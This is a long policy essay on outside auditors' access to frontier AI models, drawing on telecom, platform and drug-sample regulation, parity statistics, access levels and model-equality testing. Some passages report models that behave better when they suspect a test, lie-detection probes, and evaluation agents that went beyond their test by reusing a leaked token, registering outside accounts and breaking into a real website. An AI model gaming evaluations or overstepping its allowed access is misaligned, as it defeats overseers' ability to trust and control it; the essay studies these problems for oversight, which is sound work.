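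If the average fell below 90% for two weeks in a row, Bell Atlantic would pay another $4 million. A third week would cost $8 million more, and a fourth would cost $12 million. The company could avoid each payment if it stopped signing up long-distance customers until its performance recovered.

Commissioner Gloria Tristani dissented because she thought the FCC should have made Bell Atlantic show why it should be allowed to keep adding long-distance customers. The milder approach seems to have worked, at least on the problem the FCC measured. On June 20 the FCC ended the settlement early. Its letter to the company, *Bell Atlantic-New York Consent Decree* (2000), stated that Bell Atlantic had met the required standards in reporting weeks three through seven.

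This took about four and a half months from the start of the investigation. That is fast for a regulator, but an AI evaluator working two weeks before a launch would need an answer in a day or two. The FCC's main advantage was that it could require faster service without first deciding whether Bell Atlantic had acted in bad faith.

### Why the antitrust suit failed

The day after the FCC settlement, the Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, a New York firm that bought its local phone service from AT&T, sued Bell Atlantic under antitrust law. The firm alleged that Bell Atlantic had put its own orders ahead of competitors' orders, which it filled late or not at all, to discourage customers from switching.

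In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the law firm. It held that the 1996 Act created new duties to share a network but did not make breaching them an antitrust violation. Antitrust law generally allows even a monopolist to choose whom it deals with. The law firm relied on a case in which the owner of three ski mountains had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth. That company had given up a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, which suggested it wanted to harm its competitor. Bell Atlantic had never shared its network voluntarily, so the court thought its failure to meet a legal duty to share was not evidence of its motives.

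The court also doubted that judges could supervise this kind of access. New York and other states had argued that competitors faced "death by a thousand cuts". The court replied that identifying those cuts would be daunting for a court without specialist knowledge, because the disputes were technical, numerous and constantly changing. A remedy would require the day-to-day supervision that regulators exist to provide. The FCC and the state commission had already responded to the lost orders with penalties and weekly or daily reporting, and the court thought antitrust law could add little to this. All nine justices agreed on the result, although three would have dismissed the case because the law firm was only indirectly affected.

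Antitrust law would be an odd tool for an AI auditor, because the auditor isn't usually the developer's competitor. But the court's reasoning in *Trinko* is still a strong warning against leaving disputes about delay to ordinary lawsuits. The court was willing to rely on regulation because two regulators were already measuring delays and ordering faster access. Illinois roughly leaves such disputes to lawsuits, because no official there measures how long the auditor waits or can order faster access.

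### Comparing the auditor's wait with the staff's

A developer accused of delay can usually say that its servers are busy and its own researchers are waiting in the same queue, which outsiders cannot check. A parity rule makes this claim testable because it compares auditors' waits with those of the developer's researchers.

Bell Atlantic's competitors proposed a statistical test for parity, which New York adopted and the FCC examined in detail when it approved the company's application. Applied to waiting times, it is:

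z = (outsiders' mean − insiders' mean) / (insiders' standard deviation × √(1/n_in + 1/n_out))

The top of the fraction is how much longer outsiders wait on average. The bottom estimates how large a difference could easily arise by chance, given how much insiders' waits vary (their standard deviation) and the number of insider and outsider requests (n_in and n_out). A larger z is stronger evidence that the two groups are getting different service. New York used the opposite sign, so worse service for competitors produced a negative score, and it treated a score below −1.645 as a failure. The equivalent here is a score above +1.645.

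If the company serves both groups alike, z will exceed that threshold about 5% of the time. A regulator that tracks 20 kinds of request can therefore expect about one false alarm per reporting period, so it should look for large or repeated failures.

Suppose a developer's own staff make 200 requests for model logs and wait an average of two days, with a standard deviation of 1.5 days. The auditor makes 15 such requests and waits an average of four days. The standard error of the two-day difference is 1.5 × √(1/200 + 1/15), or about 0.40 days, so z is about 5. That is far above the cutoff of 1.645, which makes chance a very poor explanation for the auditor's longer wait.

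The test uses only the insiders' standard deviation, so a developer cannot benefit from making the auditor's waits erratic. Suppose the auditor's waits in this example varied widely, with a standard deviation of six days. The usual version of the test, which uses both groups' standard deviations, would give a z of only about 1.3, and the developer would pass. The developer could therefore hide a longer average wait by making the waits unpredictable, which is itself a burden on the auditor.

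Fifteen requests are too few to apply the formula with confidence. Under Bell Atlantic's *Statistical Methodologies* (2000), the company used the formula only if each group had at least 30 cases, and used a permutation test for 10 to 29. Here, a computer would draw 15 of the 215 waiting times at random, repeat this many thousands of times, and count how often the average was at least as long as the auditor's four-day average. If this happened in fewer than 5% of the draws, the developer would fail. With fewer than ten cases, Bell Atlantic's rules allowed no finding.

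The small number of requests is a serious limitation for AI audits. Telephone companies processed thousands of orders a month, but an auditor might make eight requests for logs in a year. Regulators could partly solve this by combining requests from several auditors or over several years, provided the requests are similar enough to compare.

Some requests also have no internal equivalent. Bell Atlantic didn't send order notices to its own sales staff, so the FCC had no internal notices to compare with those sent to competitors. It therefore asked whether Bell Atlantic's service gave an efficient competitor "a meaningful opportunity to compete", and used fixed three-day limits in the settlement. The same problem would arise with AI developers. An employee might wait in the same queue as an auditor for computing power, but employees don't normally need an outsider's security clearance or permission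 to take notes off the premises, so an access law would need fixed deadlines for those requests.

### Passing the test while still delaying

A developer could meet the parity standard in the example above and still delay the most important request. Suppose it answers 14 of the auditor's 15 requests in one day each but takes 20 days to answer the other, which concerns a failed safety test. The auditor's average wait is about 2.3 days, z is about 0.7, and the developer passes easily. A regulator should therefore also look at the longest waits and what the auditor requested in those cases.

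The developer could also slow down its own staff's access, or compare the auditor only with staff who wait a long time. If employees routinely wait 20 days for archived training records, an auditor who waits 20 days has received equal treatment, even if the model launches after 10 days. The developer could make a 20-day wait look normal by comparing the auditor with new contractors instead of the safety team, which may get the same records in an afternoon.

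The effect of a deadline depends on who decides when the clock starts and stops. Under Bell Atlantic's settlement with the FCC, the company could count a complaint about a missing notice as cleared once it had asked the competitor to resubmit the order, even though the competitor then had to wait again. The FCC's staff evidently saw this risk, because the settlement also included a count of the resubmitted orders that Bell Atlantic's systems rejected as duplicates. An AI developer could similarly return a request as incomplete on the last permitted day and restart the clock when the auditor sends a corrected version.

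Excluding results can be just as useful to a company that wants to delay. Bell Atlantic's rules let it propose excluding results distorted by an unusual event, such as a competitor placing more than 30% of its monthly orders in one day. Bell Atlantic had to provide the data and show that it had treated the competitor like its own customers. In telecoms this protection was sensible, because one failed cable could produce hundreds of related complaints. But an auditor normally sends most of its requests in the first few days. If it sent eight of its 15 requests on the first day and the developer succeeded in excluding them, the remaining seven would be too few to support any finding.

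All of this assumes that the waiting times are recorded accurately. In New York, the state commission's staff checked every month that Bell Atlantic's reported results followed the agreed definitions, and KPMG reviewed how the company collected the data. An auditor of AI models should also keep its own dated list of requests and replies, because the list takes little work to keep and a delay is hard to argue about later without it.

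### BT's deemed consent

In Britain, BT used an exception in its contracts to extend its own deadlines. Openreach, then a division of BT, installed high-speed lines that other telecoms companies needed to serve businesses and carry mobile and broadband traffic. It generally had 30 working days to install a line and owed its customers compensation if it was late.

The contracts allowed Openreach to extend a deadline in certain circumstances by treating the customer as having agreed, which the industry called "deemed consent". This was reasonable because problems that were not Openreach's fault, such as a landowner refusing to let engineers onto a site, could delay an installation, and negotiating every new date would have been wasteful.

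In March 2017 the British regulator, Ofcom, fined BT £42 million for misusing this exception between January 2013 and December 2014. Ofcom found that Openreach had applied deemed consent inadequately and retrospectively, so that some late installations appeared to be on time and customers received less compensation than BT owed them. Ofcom had reduced the fine by 30% because BT admitted liability. BT also agreed to compensate the affected companies in full, which it expected to cost about £300 million.

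An AI audit contract could easily contain a similar clause. A developer needs a way to extend a deadline when a data centre fails or its security team is dealing with an attack, and auditors may not want to sign a form for every extension. The BT case suggests that the developer should have to request an extension before the deadline passes, state the reason and the new date, and get an explicit reply from the auditor. If they disagree, the regulator should decide. The final audit report should list every extension, so that readers can check whether the developer tended to report emergencies after the auditor asked difficult questions.

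### Apple's request process

The European Commission went further with Apple by regulating how it handles requests as well as the final deadline. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large technology platforms, requires Apple to let other companies' products work, free of charge, with the same iPhone and iPad features that its own products use. A headphone or watch maker, for instance, may need Apple to open a feature before its product can connect as smoothly as Apple's.

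Apple had created a process for developers to request this. Apple decided whether a request qualified, how much work it would take and when that work would happen, so it had much of the control that AI developers have over audits. On March 19, 2025, the Commission adopted a decision specifying how Apple must run the process.

The decision divides a request into stages, each with its own time limit. Apple first determines whether the request falls within its legal duty. If it does, Apple plans how to provide the feature, then develops and releases it, with more time for solutions that need more engineering. Apple also has to give developers better access to technical documentation, keep them informed of progress and explain any rejection, which they can challenge.

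Separate deadlines for each stage prevent Apple from spending the whole period on preliminary questions. With a single six-month deadline, a developer might learn in the last week that Apple considered the request ineligible. An early deadline for the eligibility decision gives the developer time to object or revise the request. The early documentation also helps, because outsiders often make poor requests when they don't know what exists inside the company.

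Apple objected that the Commission's demands would add bureaucracy, slow its work and force it to give new features away. In 2025 it asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, so Apple has to comply unless the court orders otherwise. It is too early to call the process a proven success, since a feature can take many months to build and Apple could meet every time limit and still produce disappointing results.

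An AI law could borrow the stages but would need much shorter limits, because most audit requests are for things that already exist. A developer might have two business days to say whether a request is complete and give reasons for any refusal. It could have five days to deliver existing records or a working account. If it had to build something new, such as a secure way to search training data, it could use those five days to propose a delivery date, and the auditor could appeal to the regulator if that date was too late to be useful. A corrected request would keep its original date unless the auditor changed what it asked for.

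Five days may be too short for a small developer or a very large archive, so a regulator should be able to adjust the deadlines. What happens to the release when a developer misses a deadline matters more than the deadline's exact length. If the developer's delays shorten testing by eight days, the auditor should get eight more days before the launch.

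## Tools, depth of access and security restrictions

An auditor who gets the full testing period can still learn little if the developer supplies the wrong tools. Powerful tools carry security risks, so a developer sometimes has a good reason to withhold them, but it is hard to tell when security is only an excuse.

### Which tools each question needs

The table, drawn mainly from Charnock and colleagues, matches common audit questions to tools. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Activations are the numbers a model calculates internally while producing an answer.

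| Audit question | Tools the auditor needs | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail? | Many queries and a workable rate limit | Rare failures never appear |
| How likely is one particular answer? | Token probabilities | The auditor needs thousands of samples to estimate it |
| Could the model do harm if someone removed its safeguards? | Filters off, a version without training to refuse, fine-tuning | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
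| Do the safeguards work? | The filters' own responses, ideally the filters themselves | The auditor can't tell which safeguard stopped a request |
| Did the model behave well because it suspected a test? | Reasoning traces and activations | Good behaviour may disappear after release |
| What can the model do on a long task? | A realistic test environment with software tools | A low score may reflect the environment |
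| Did the developer run the tests it promised? | Logs and staff | Deeper access to the model adds little |

Access to token probabilities greatly reduces the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a dangerous question once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing one "yes". An evaluator who sees the probabilities can read the figure of 0.0001 from a single response. For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens. This works only for wording the evaluator thought of in advance, and a model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways, so the evaluator still needs to sample some answers.

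The test environment is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the model. If the environment lacks a working code interpreter, for example, an evaluator may report that the model is bad at hacking when it only lacked the necessary tools.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the usual assumption in debates about audit access that deeper access gives better results. They jointly varied access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or transcripts), and computing power.

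The "auditor" in these experiments was a small neural network called a probe. The researchers trained it on labelled examples, such as replies marked as honest or as lies, and tested it on new ones. They measured computing power by the size of the probe. After running every combination of resources 64 times, they drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If a line runs from deep access with little data to shallow access with plenty of data, an auditor can make up for shallower access with more data.

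| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | The same | Reply text, token probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
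| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, in this case two. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output.

In the fairness task, data and computing power mattered most. The fairness gap is the absolute difference between two averages, so it runs from 0 to 1:

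gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of deeper access makes sense because the outputs already contain everything needed to calculate the gap. If a developer allowed an auditor only ten queries, more queries would help the auditor more than access to the model's activations.

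The manipulation task gave nearly the opposite result. The simulated developer returned the model's answer to a similar input that the model had classified differently. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

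Access to the model's hidden layers mattered most for detecting lies, and a single layer provided most of the benefit. The language models had been instructed to deceive in some conversations, and the probe could not see those instructions. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer scored 0.92. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score was 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

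The averages hide large differences between models. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access therefore raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral and by 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral's was also the only model for which extra data could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator that based its access rules on Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral's model too little access.

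Whether one resource can replace another depends mostly on whether the information an auditor needs reaches the model's output. When it does, more queries can compensate for shallow access, but no number of queries will reveal information that never reaches the output, as with the manipulated predictions. Charnock and colleagues had argued earlier in 2026 that the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutes, because some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outputs even with full documentation. That seems right for hidden behaviours but too general for questions about fairness.

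These experiments are a long way from an audit of a frontier model. The classifiers had five input features, and the largest language model had 72 billion parameters and freely available weights. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks don't represent all audits, and that better methods might achieve more with the same resources. Their contour plots may also overstate what an auditor could achieve, because they show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which a real auditor could not pick out in advance. The exact numbers probably won't apply to frontier models, but the recommendation that rules should specify access, data and computing power together seems sound.

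### Access Levels and the case for white-box access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels (AL) that combine tools, information and time, to let developers and evaluators say what they mean by "appropriate" access under the EU Code of Practice.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, reasoning traces, versions from different stages of training, a version without training to refuse, filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective, and the filters themselves |
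| Information | System prompt, broad outline of training data, safeguards, assertions about internal tests | Adds detailed test methods and settings | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

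Gradients show how a model's output would change if its internal numbers changed slightly, which helps an evaluator search for weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods. The Code allows other interpretations. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers because existing safeguards can probably handle its risks. As of January 2026, they believed no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

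The levels are useful shorthand, but a contract should still list the tools because definitions of the levels differ. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted the same three labels a few months later, but moved raw reasoning traces from AL1 to AL2 and included the weights in AL3. An evaluator promised "AL1" could therefore get the traces under the earlier definition but not under the later one.

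Evaluators who look for deception want deeper access than AL2. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the o3 model. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when it inserted such passages. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it required editing the model's reasoning partway through.

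A model may suspect it is being tested without mentioning this in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning isn't always enough. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on its Mythos Preview model, which found signs of unstated suspicion in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its suspicion in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

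Apollo wants outside evaluators to get, at minimum, raw reasoning traces, activations, fine-tuning, the relevant tools, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, it wants them to have access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators have, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

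Apollo has a professional interest in deeper access, but the o3 experiment is hard to dismiss. Apollo's argument is weaker on how reliably activations reveal deception. When Goyal and colleagues tried their lie detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lies, such as a model pretending not to know something, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made the detectors slightly worse at spotting unfamiliar lies, perhaps because they had learned the quirks of the lies they were trained on. An auditor who found no deception in a model's activations might therefore have the wrong detector. Suppressing a model's suspicion and checking whether its behaviour changes avoids some of this problem, provided the developer has found the right internal signal.

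The lie experiments also suggest a compromise. The probes used a compressed summary of the activations, with 256 numbers per layer, averaged over the whole reply. For some tests, a developer might be able to supply a similar summary from one or two layers without revealing much about the model's design. Someone would have to test this on frontier models, and Mistral's results suggest that one layer won't always be enough.

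### What a developer has to fear

The worst outcome of deeper access would be the theft of a model's weights. A thief could run the model without its filters, train away its refusals, and pass it on to others, and the developer could not recall it. Even without the weights, a rival could build a similar model if it learned how the developer had trained the original, or it could train its own model on large numbers of the original's answers, a technique called distillation.

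In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors made worse by inadequate protection. The leak is a strong argument against handing out copies of the weights, but it is less relevant to evaluators who work through an API or on the developer's premises.

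Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, after three workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. The report rates how much each type of access could contribute to each kind of harm. The table gives the ratings for the types of access most relevant to audits.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of training methods | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
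|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

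A "high" rating means the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much risk remains after precautions, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

A developer could easily use the matrix to justify restrictions that its ratings don't support. The row for reading internals, for instance, combines activations with weights. Its "high" rating for theft is a poor reason to refuse activations, because seeing a few of them doesn't give someone the model, whereas copying the weights does. Queries rate "high" for bypassing safeguards, but developers often ask evaluators to do this, and the danger is that the evaluators' methods leak afterwards.

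The report also proposes controls for each risk. Those against theft include secure hardware, environments that block exports, session logs, staff screening and rules on destroying data. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically so that access doesn't outlast its purpose. These precautions take time and money, and the developer has to provide most of the technical ones, but they let an auditor keep working.

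Evaluations can also harm outsiders, as OpenAI (2026) described in a post on August 4. The UK's AI Security Institute had told agents from OpenAI and another company to break into simulated networks. The institute turned off the filters against cyberattacks and gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It named the networks they could attack but didn't explicitly tell them how they could use the internet.

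The institute identified 19 events in which the agents went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model reused an access token that the other company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside internet services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet, but the setup did not work. The test started on July 25. Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and the institute contained the activity about an hour later.

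The security firm Irregular told its agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The fictional target of one exercise happened to share its name with a real website, so an OpenAI model broke into the real site and found and used credentials for it.

OpenAI responded with a post in which it announced a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how OpenAI assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, credentials, monitoring and when to stop a test. OpenAI announced no new restrictions in the post and said it wanted to preserve the value of rigorous independent evaluation.

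The review could reasonably lead to stricter conditions. A developer should not connect a capable hacking agent to the internet just because an evaluator asks for realism. But the two incidents had fairly specific causes (unclear instructions and a configuration error), and better isolation and monitoring would address both while leaving the filters off. Denying unfiltered models only to outside evaluators would also be hard to justify, because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal evaluation that OpenAI had run without its production filters, in what it described as a highly isolated environment.

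### Documentation that rivals could not use

Developers can also provide tools that look complete but don't work. The European Commission spent years dealing with this problem with Microsoft. In March 2004, it found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position and ordered the company to disclose how Windows computers and servers communicate. Rivals needed "complete and accurate" documentation so that their server software could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's did.

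Microsoft delivered documentation that the Commission considered inadequate. In November 2005, the Commission warned that Microsoft could face penalties of up to €2 million a day from December 15. According to the European Commission's *12 juli* (2006), the press release on its final decision, the information was still incomplete and inaccurate on June 20, 2006. The Commission imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, which Out-Law News breaks down as €1.5 million for each of 187 days.

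Microsoft's *Statement on July 12 Fine Announced by European Commission* (2006) blamed a lack of clarity in the original decision and cited two years of good-faith efforts. The Commission replied that the obligations were specific from the start and that Microsoft had to produce usable documentation. The Commission relied on an independent monitoring trustee and outside technical advisers, who could judge whether the documents met the standard, and it did not have to prove bad faith. Out-Law News reported that rivals would then decide whether further material was sufficient.

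In the United States, a 2002 antitrust judgment required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows used to communicate with its servers. It also created a technical committee of three software experts with access to Microsoft's source code. The committee could find faults in the protocol documentation but could not make Microsoft correct them quickly. The corrections took so long that the court extended the judgment, which was due to expire in 2007, until 2011.

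An AI law could define tools by what an auditor can do with them. Before testing starts, the auditor could try to reproduce one of the developer's own published results using the account, environment and instructions it has received. A failed attempt might mean that the developer has not yet provided access, that the auditor lacks skill or that the published result was wrong, so someone with technical knowledge would have to find the cause.

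High prices can also limit access to tools. The Commission later fined Microsoft again for charging rivals prohibitive royalties, which in its view made the offer of information pointless. Computing costs could limit an AI auditor in the same way. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of API credits at OpenAI, and if it had had to pay for them, its team might have had to read far fewer transcripts.

### Drug samples and safety programmes

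Security reasons for restricting access are harder to judge than faulty documents because they are often true. Makers of generic drugs faced this problem in the United States. To get approval for a copy of a brand-name drug, a generic maker must buy samples of the original and test the copy against them. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires safety programmes for some dangerous drugs, and these programmes can limit who may distribute or receive the drugs. One such programme covers thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

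Some brand-name companies cited these programmes when they refused to sell samples to generic makers. The danger was real, but the companies also had an interest in delaying competitors. Accepting every safety argument would have let them block generics indefinitely, but ignoring safety could have put people in the tests at risk.

Congress dealt with this in the CREATES Act of December 2019. A generic maker can sue if the brand-name company does not supply enough of the drug on commercially reasonable terms within 31 days, and a court can order the sale. If a safety programme restricts the drug's distribution, the generic maker must first get authorisation from the FDA. To get it for tests on people, the generic maker generally has to show that it will protect them about as well as the programme would. The FDA therefore decides whether the buyer can handle the drug safely, rather than the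 company that would lose sales.

An AI auditor would not have time to wait a month and then go to court before a launch. The division of labour is still a good model, because the developer can raise a real danger but does not make the final decision on whether it justifies refusing access.

### A test for restrictions

These cases suggest four requirements for any security restriction on an auditor:

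1. The developer states the threat, including what could leak or go wrong, through which tool, and who could exploit it.
2. The restriction is the least restrictive measure that would adequately address that threat.
3. The developer applies the same rule to its own staff who do comparable work, or explains why outsiders pose a greater risk.
4. If the auditor objects, a neutral expert rules quickly.

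A developer could easily justify refusing to let an auditor copy the weights, because they could be stolen, no contract could undo the theft, and a sensible developer would not let its own evaluators take the weights home either. It probably could not justify withholding all activations, because it could supply them through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. It could justify requiring an isolated environment for cyberattack tests, given the incidents of July 2026. It could not justify requiring the auditor to leave the filters on if its own team tests without them in the same environment.

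If describing a threat in detail might itself reveal a weakness, the developer could describe it only to the neutral expert, who would confirm to the auditor that the reason exists. A developer that discovers an attack in progress can't wait for a ruling, so it should be able to cut off access at once, as long as it gives its reasons within a day and restores access when the danger has passed.

Treating outside evaluators exactly like staff isn't always reasonable, because they may also work for rivals. Contractors and financial auditors are sometimes a better comparison. For instance, if a developer lets a consulting firm's engineers read its internal test reports on their own laptops, it will struggle to explain why a safety auditor can read the same reports only in a supervised room.

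### Applying the test to a ban on notes

Illinois lets developers limit auditors' note-taking, and a developer might want to ban it altogether. Suppose an auditor reviewing 40 runs of a biological weapons test wants to record the date, model version, score and approving manager for each, or 160 facts in all. Nobody can memorise that many reliably, and without notes the auditor would have no working papers to support its conclusions if the developer later disputed them.

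The developer can cite a credible threat for part of this material, because the test questions may describe dangerous methods and the model's answers may be even more dangerous. RUSI's matrix also rates test data and results "high" for accidental exposure, partly because they can reveal known weaknesses. But a date or a manager's name seems unlikely to help someone build a weapon. A score is harder to judge, since an attacker could use it to learn that a particular safeguard is weak.

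Several measures would be less restrictive than a total ban on notes. The auditor could take notes on a company laptop that stays on the premises, using a form with fields only for the facts the auditor needs. The developer could check the notes for a specific list of secrets before releasing them, and the auditor could store them encrypted and destroy them after an agreed period. Hurel and colleagues' list of controls includes secure storage and retention of transcripts and a ban on logging data to copy a model, but no general ban on notes.

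Comparing the auditor with the developer's own staff would probably also count against the ban on note-taking. The developer's safety reviewers almost certainly take notes, since somebody has to prepare the internal report on those 40 runs. The developer could argue that an outsider's notes are more likely to reach a rival, but that would justify keeping the notes on site or screening them before they leave, not banning them.

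If the two sides still disagree, the auditor could write its notes and store them on the premises, in a locked cabinet or an encrypted file, while a neutral expert decides. The developer would risk no leak in the meantime, and the auditor could continue working. The expert would probably forbid the auditor to copy the test questions and answers, let it record the dates, versions and names, and allow the scores under tighter storage rules. The decision should take a day or two, since the notes would already be written and the list of disputed items would be short.

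## Checking that the model and the records are genuine

An auditor with plenty of time and good tools can still reach a false conclusion if the developer provides incomplete records or a different model from the one customers use. Either can happen by accident, so auditors need ways to find discrepancies without first having to prove intent.

### One name, several systems

Customers use a hosted model's name to send it requests, but the system behind that name can change. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parts that affect the answer, including the weights, the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), the filters, the settings for choosing words, and the hardware. Developers update these parts on separate schedules, often without changing the name. For example, an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually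 agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

Any of these parts could also differ between the auditor's account and a customer's.

| What differs | An innocent reason | How it could mislead an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer released an update during the audit | The auditor gets a version with extra safety training |
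| Compression (storing the weights less precisely) | It saves memory when servers are busy | The auditor gets a weaker version and underestimates what the model can do |
| System prompt | A product team changed the model's tone | Extra instructions make the model more cautious for the auditor |
| Filters | Engineers adjusted them after false alarms | The auditor's account has stricter filters than customers have |
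| Temperature (how randomly the model chooses words) | Each product has its own default | A low setting hides rare answers |

Accidents of this kind can affect a large share of requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An evaluator who sent 500 requests at that point would have received, on average, about 80 answers from a faulty configuration, and Anthropic could not have warned the evaluator because it had not yet detected the faults.

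Some developers provide an identifier meant to show which configuration produced an answer, such as the "system fingerprint" returned by OpenAI's API. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this fingerprint for six model names over two months and concluded that none of the names referred to a stable enough configuration. The six included dated versions, which customers choose because they expect them to stay the same. Many of the changes may have been harmless, but an auditor could not tell that from the fingerprint.

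### Comparing two sets of answers

An auditor can instead send the same questions to both endpoints (the addresses where software submits requests) and compare the answers. The answers will differ even if the models are identical, because models generate text partly at random. The auditor therefore has to test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem, the two-sample test. They were studying companies that host Meta's open-weight Llama models, but the method needs only text, so it also works on closed models. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from endpoint A and endpoint B, then calculates:

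distance = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S is the average similarity between two answers. Gao and colleagues measured similarity by counting the positions where both answers had the same token or character. If A and B are the same model, an answer from A should resemble B's answers as much as it resembles A's other answers, so the distance should be close to zero.

Suppose a prompt allows only "yes" or "no". Endpoint A says "yes" 80% of the time and endpoint B 50% of the time. Two answers from A match with probability 0.68 (0.8² + 0.2²), two from B match with probability 0.5, and an answer from A matches one from B with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18.

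The auditor then has to check whether chance could produce such a distance. It can shuffle the answers between the two endpoints in a permutation test, the method Bell Atlantic used for small samples of waiting times. If A answers "yes" eight times out of ten and B five times out of ten, about 35% of the shuffles give a gap at least as large, so the result is no evidence of a difference. If A answers "yes" 80 times out of 100 and B 50 times out of 100, almost none of the shuffles do. Real tests can detect smaller differences by combining many prompts and using longer answers.

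Using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test caught a typical alteration, such as compression or watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written), about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). It was much weaker at detecting the mildest compression. It always detected the replacement of one model with another, except within the Llama family, where it caught about 75% of swaps. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

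### What later tests found

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later reported less encouraging results in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, which considered a provider that mixes answers from the real model and a substitute to avoid detection. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed version, the two-sample test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would flag one that served only the real model. Asking the model its name did not help either, because its answer rarely reveals whether it is compressed and a system prompt can instruct it to claim another identity.

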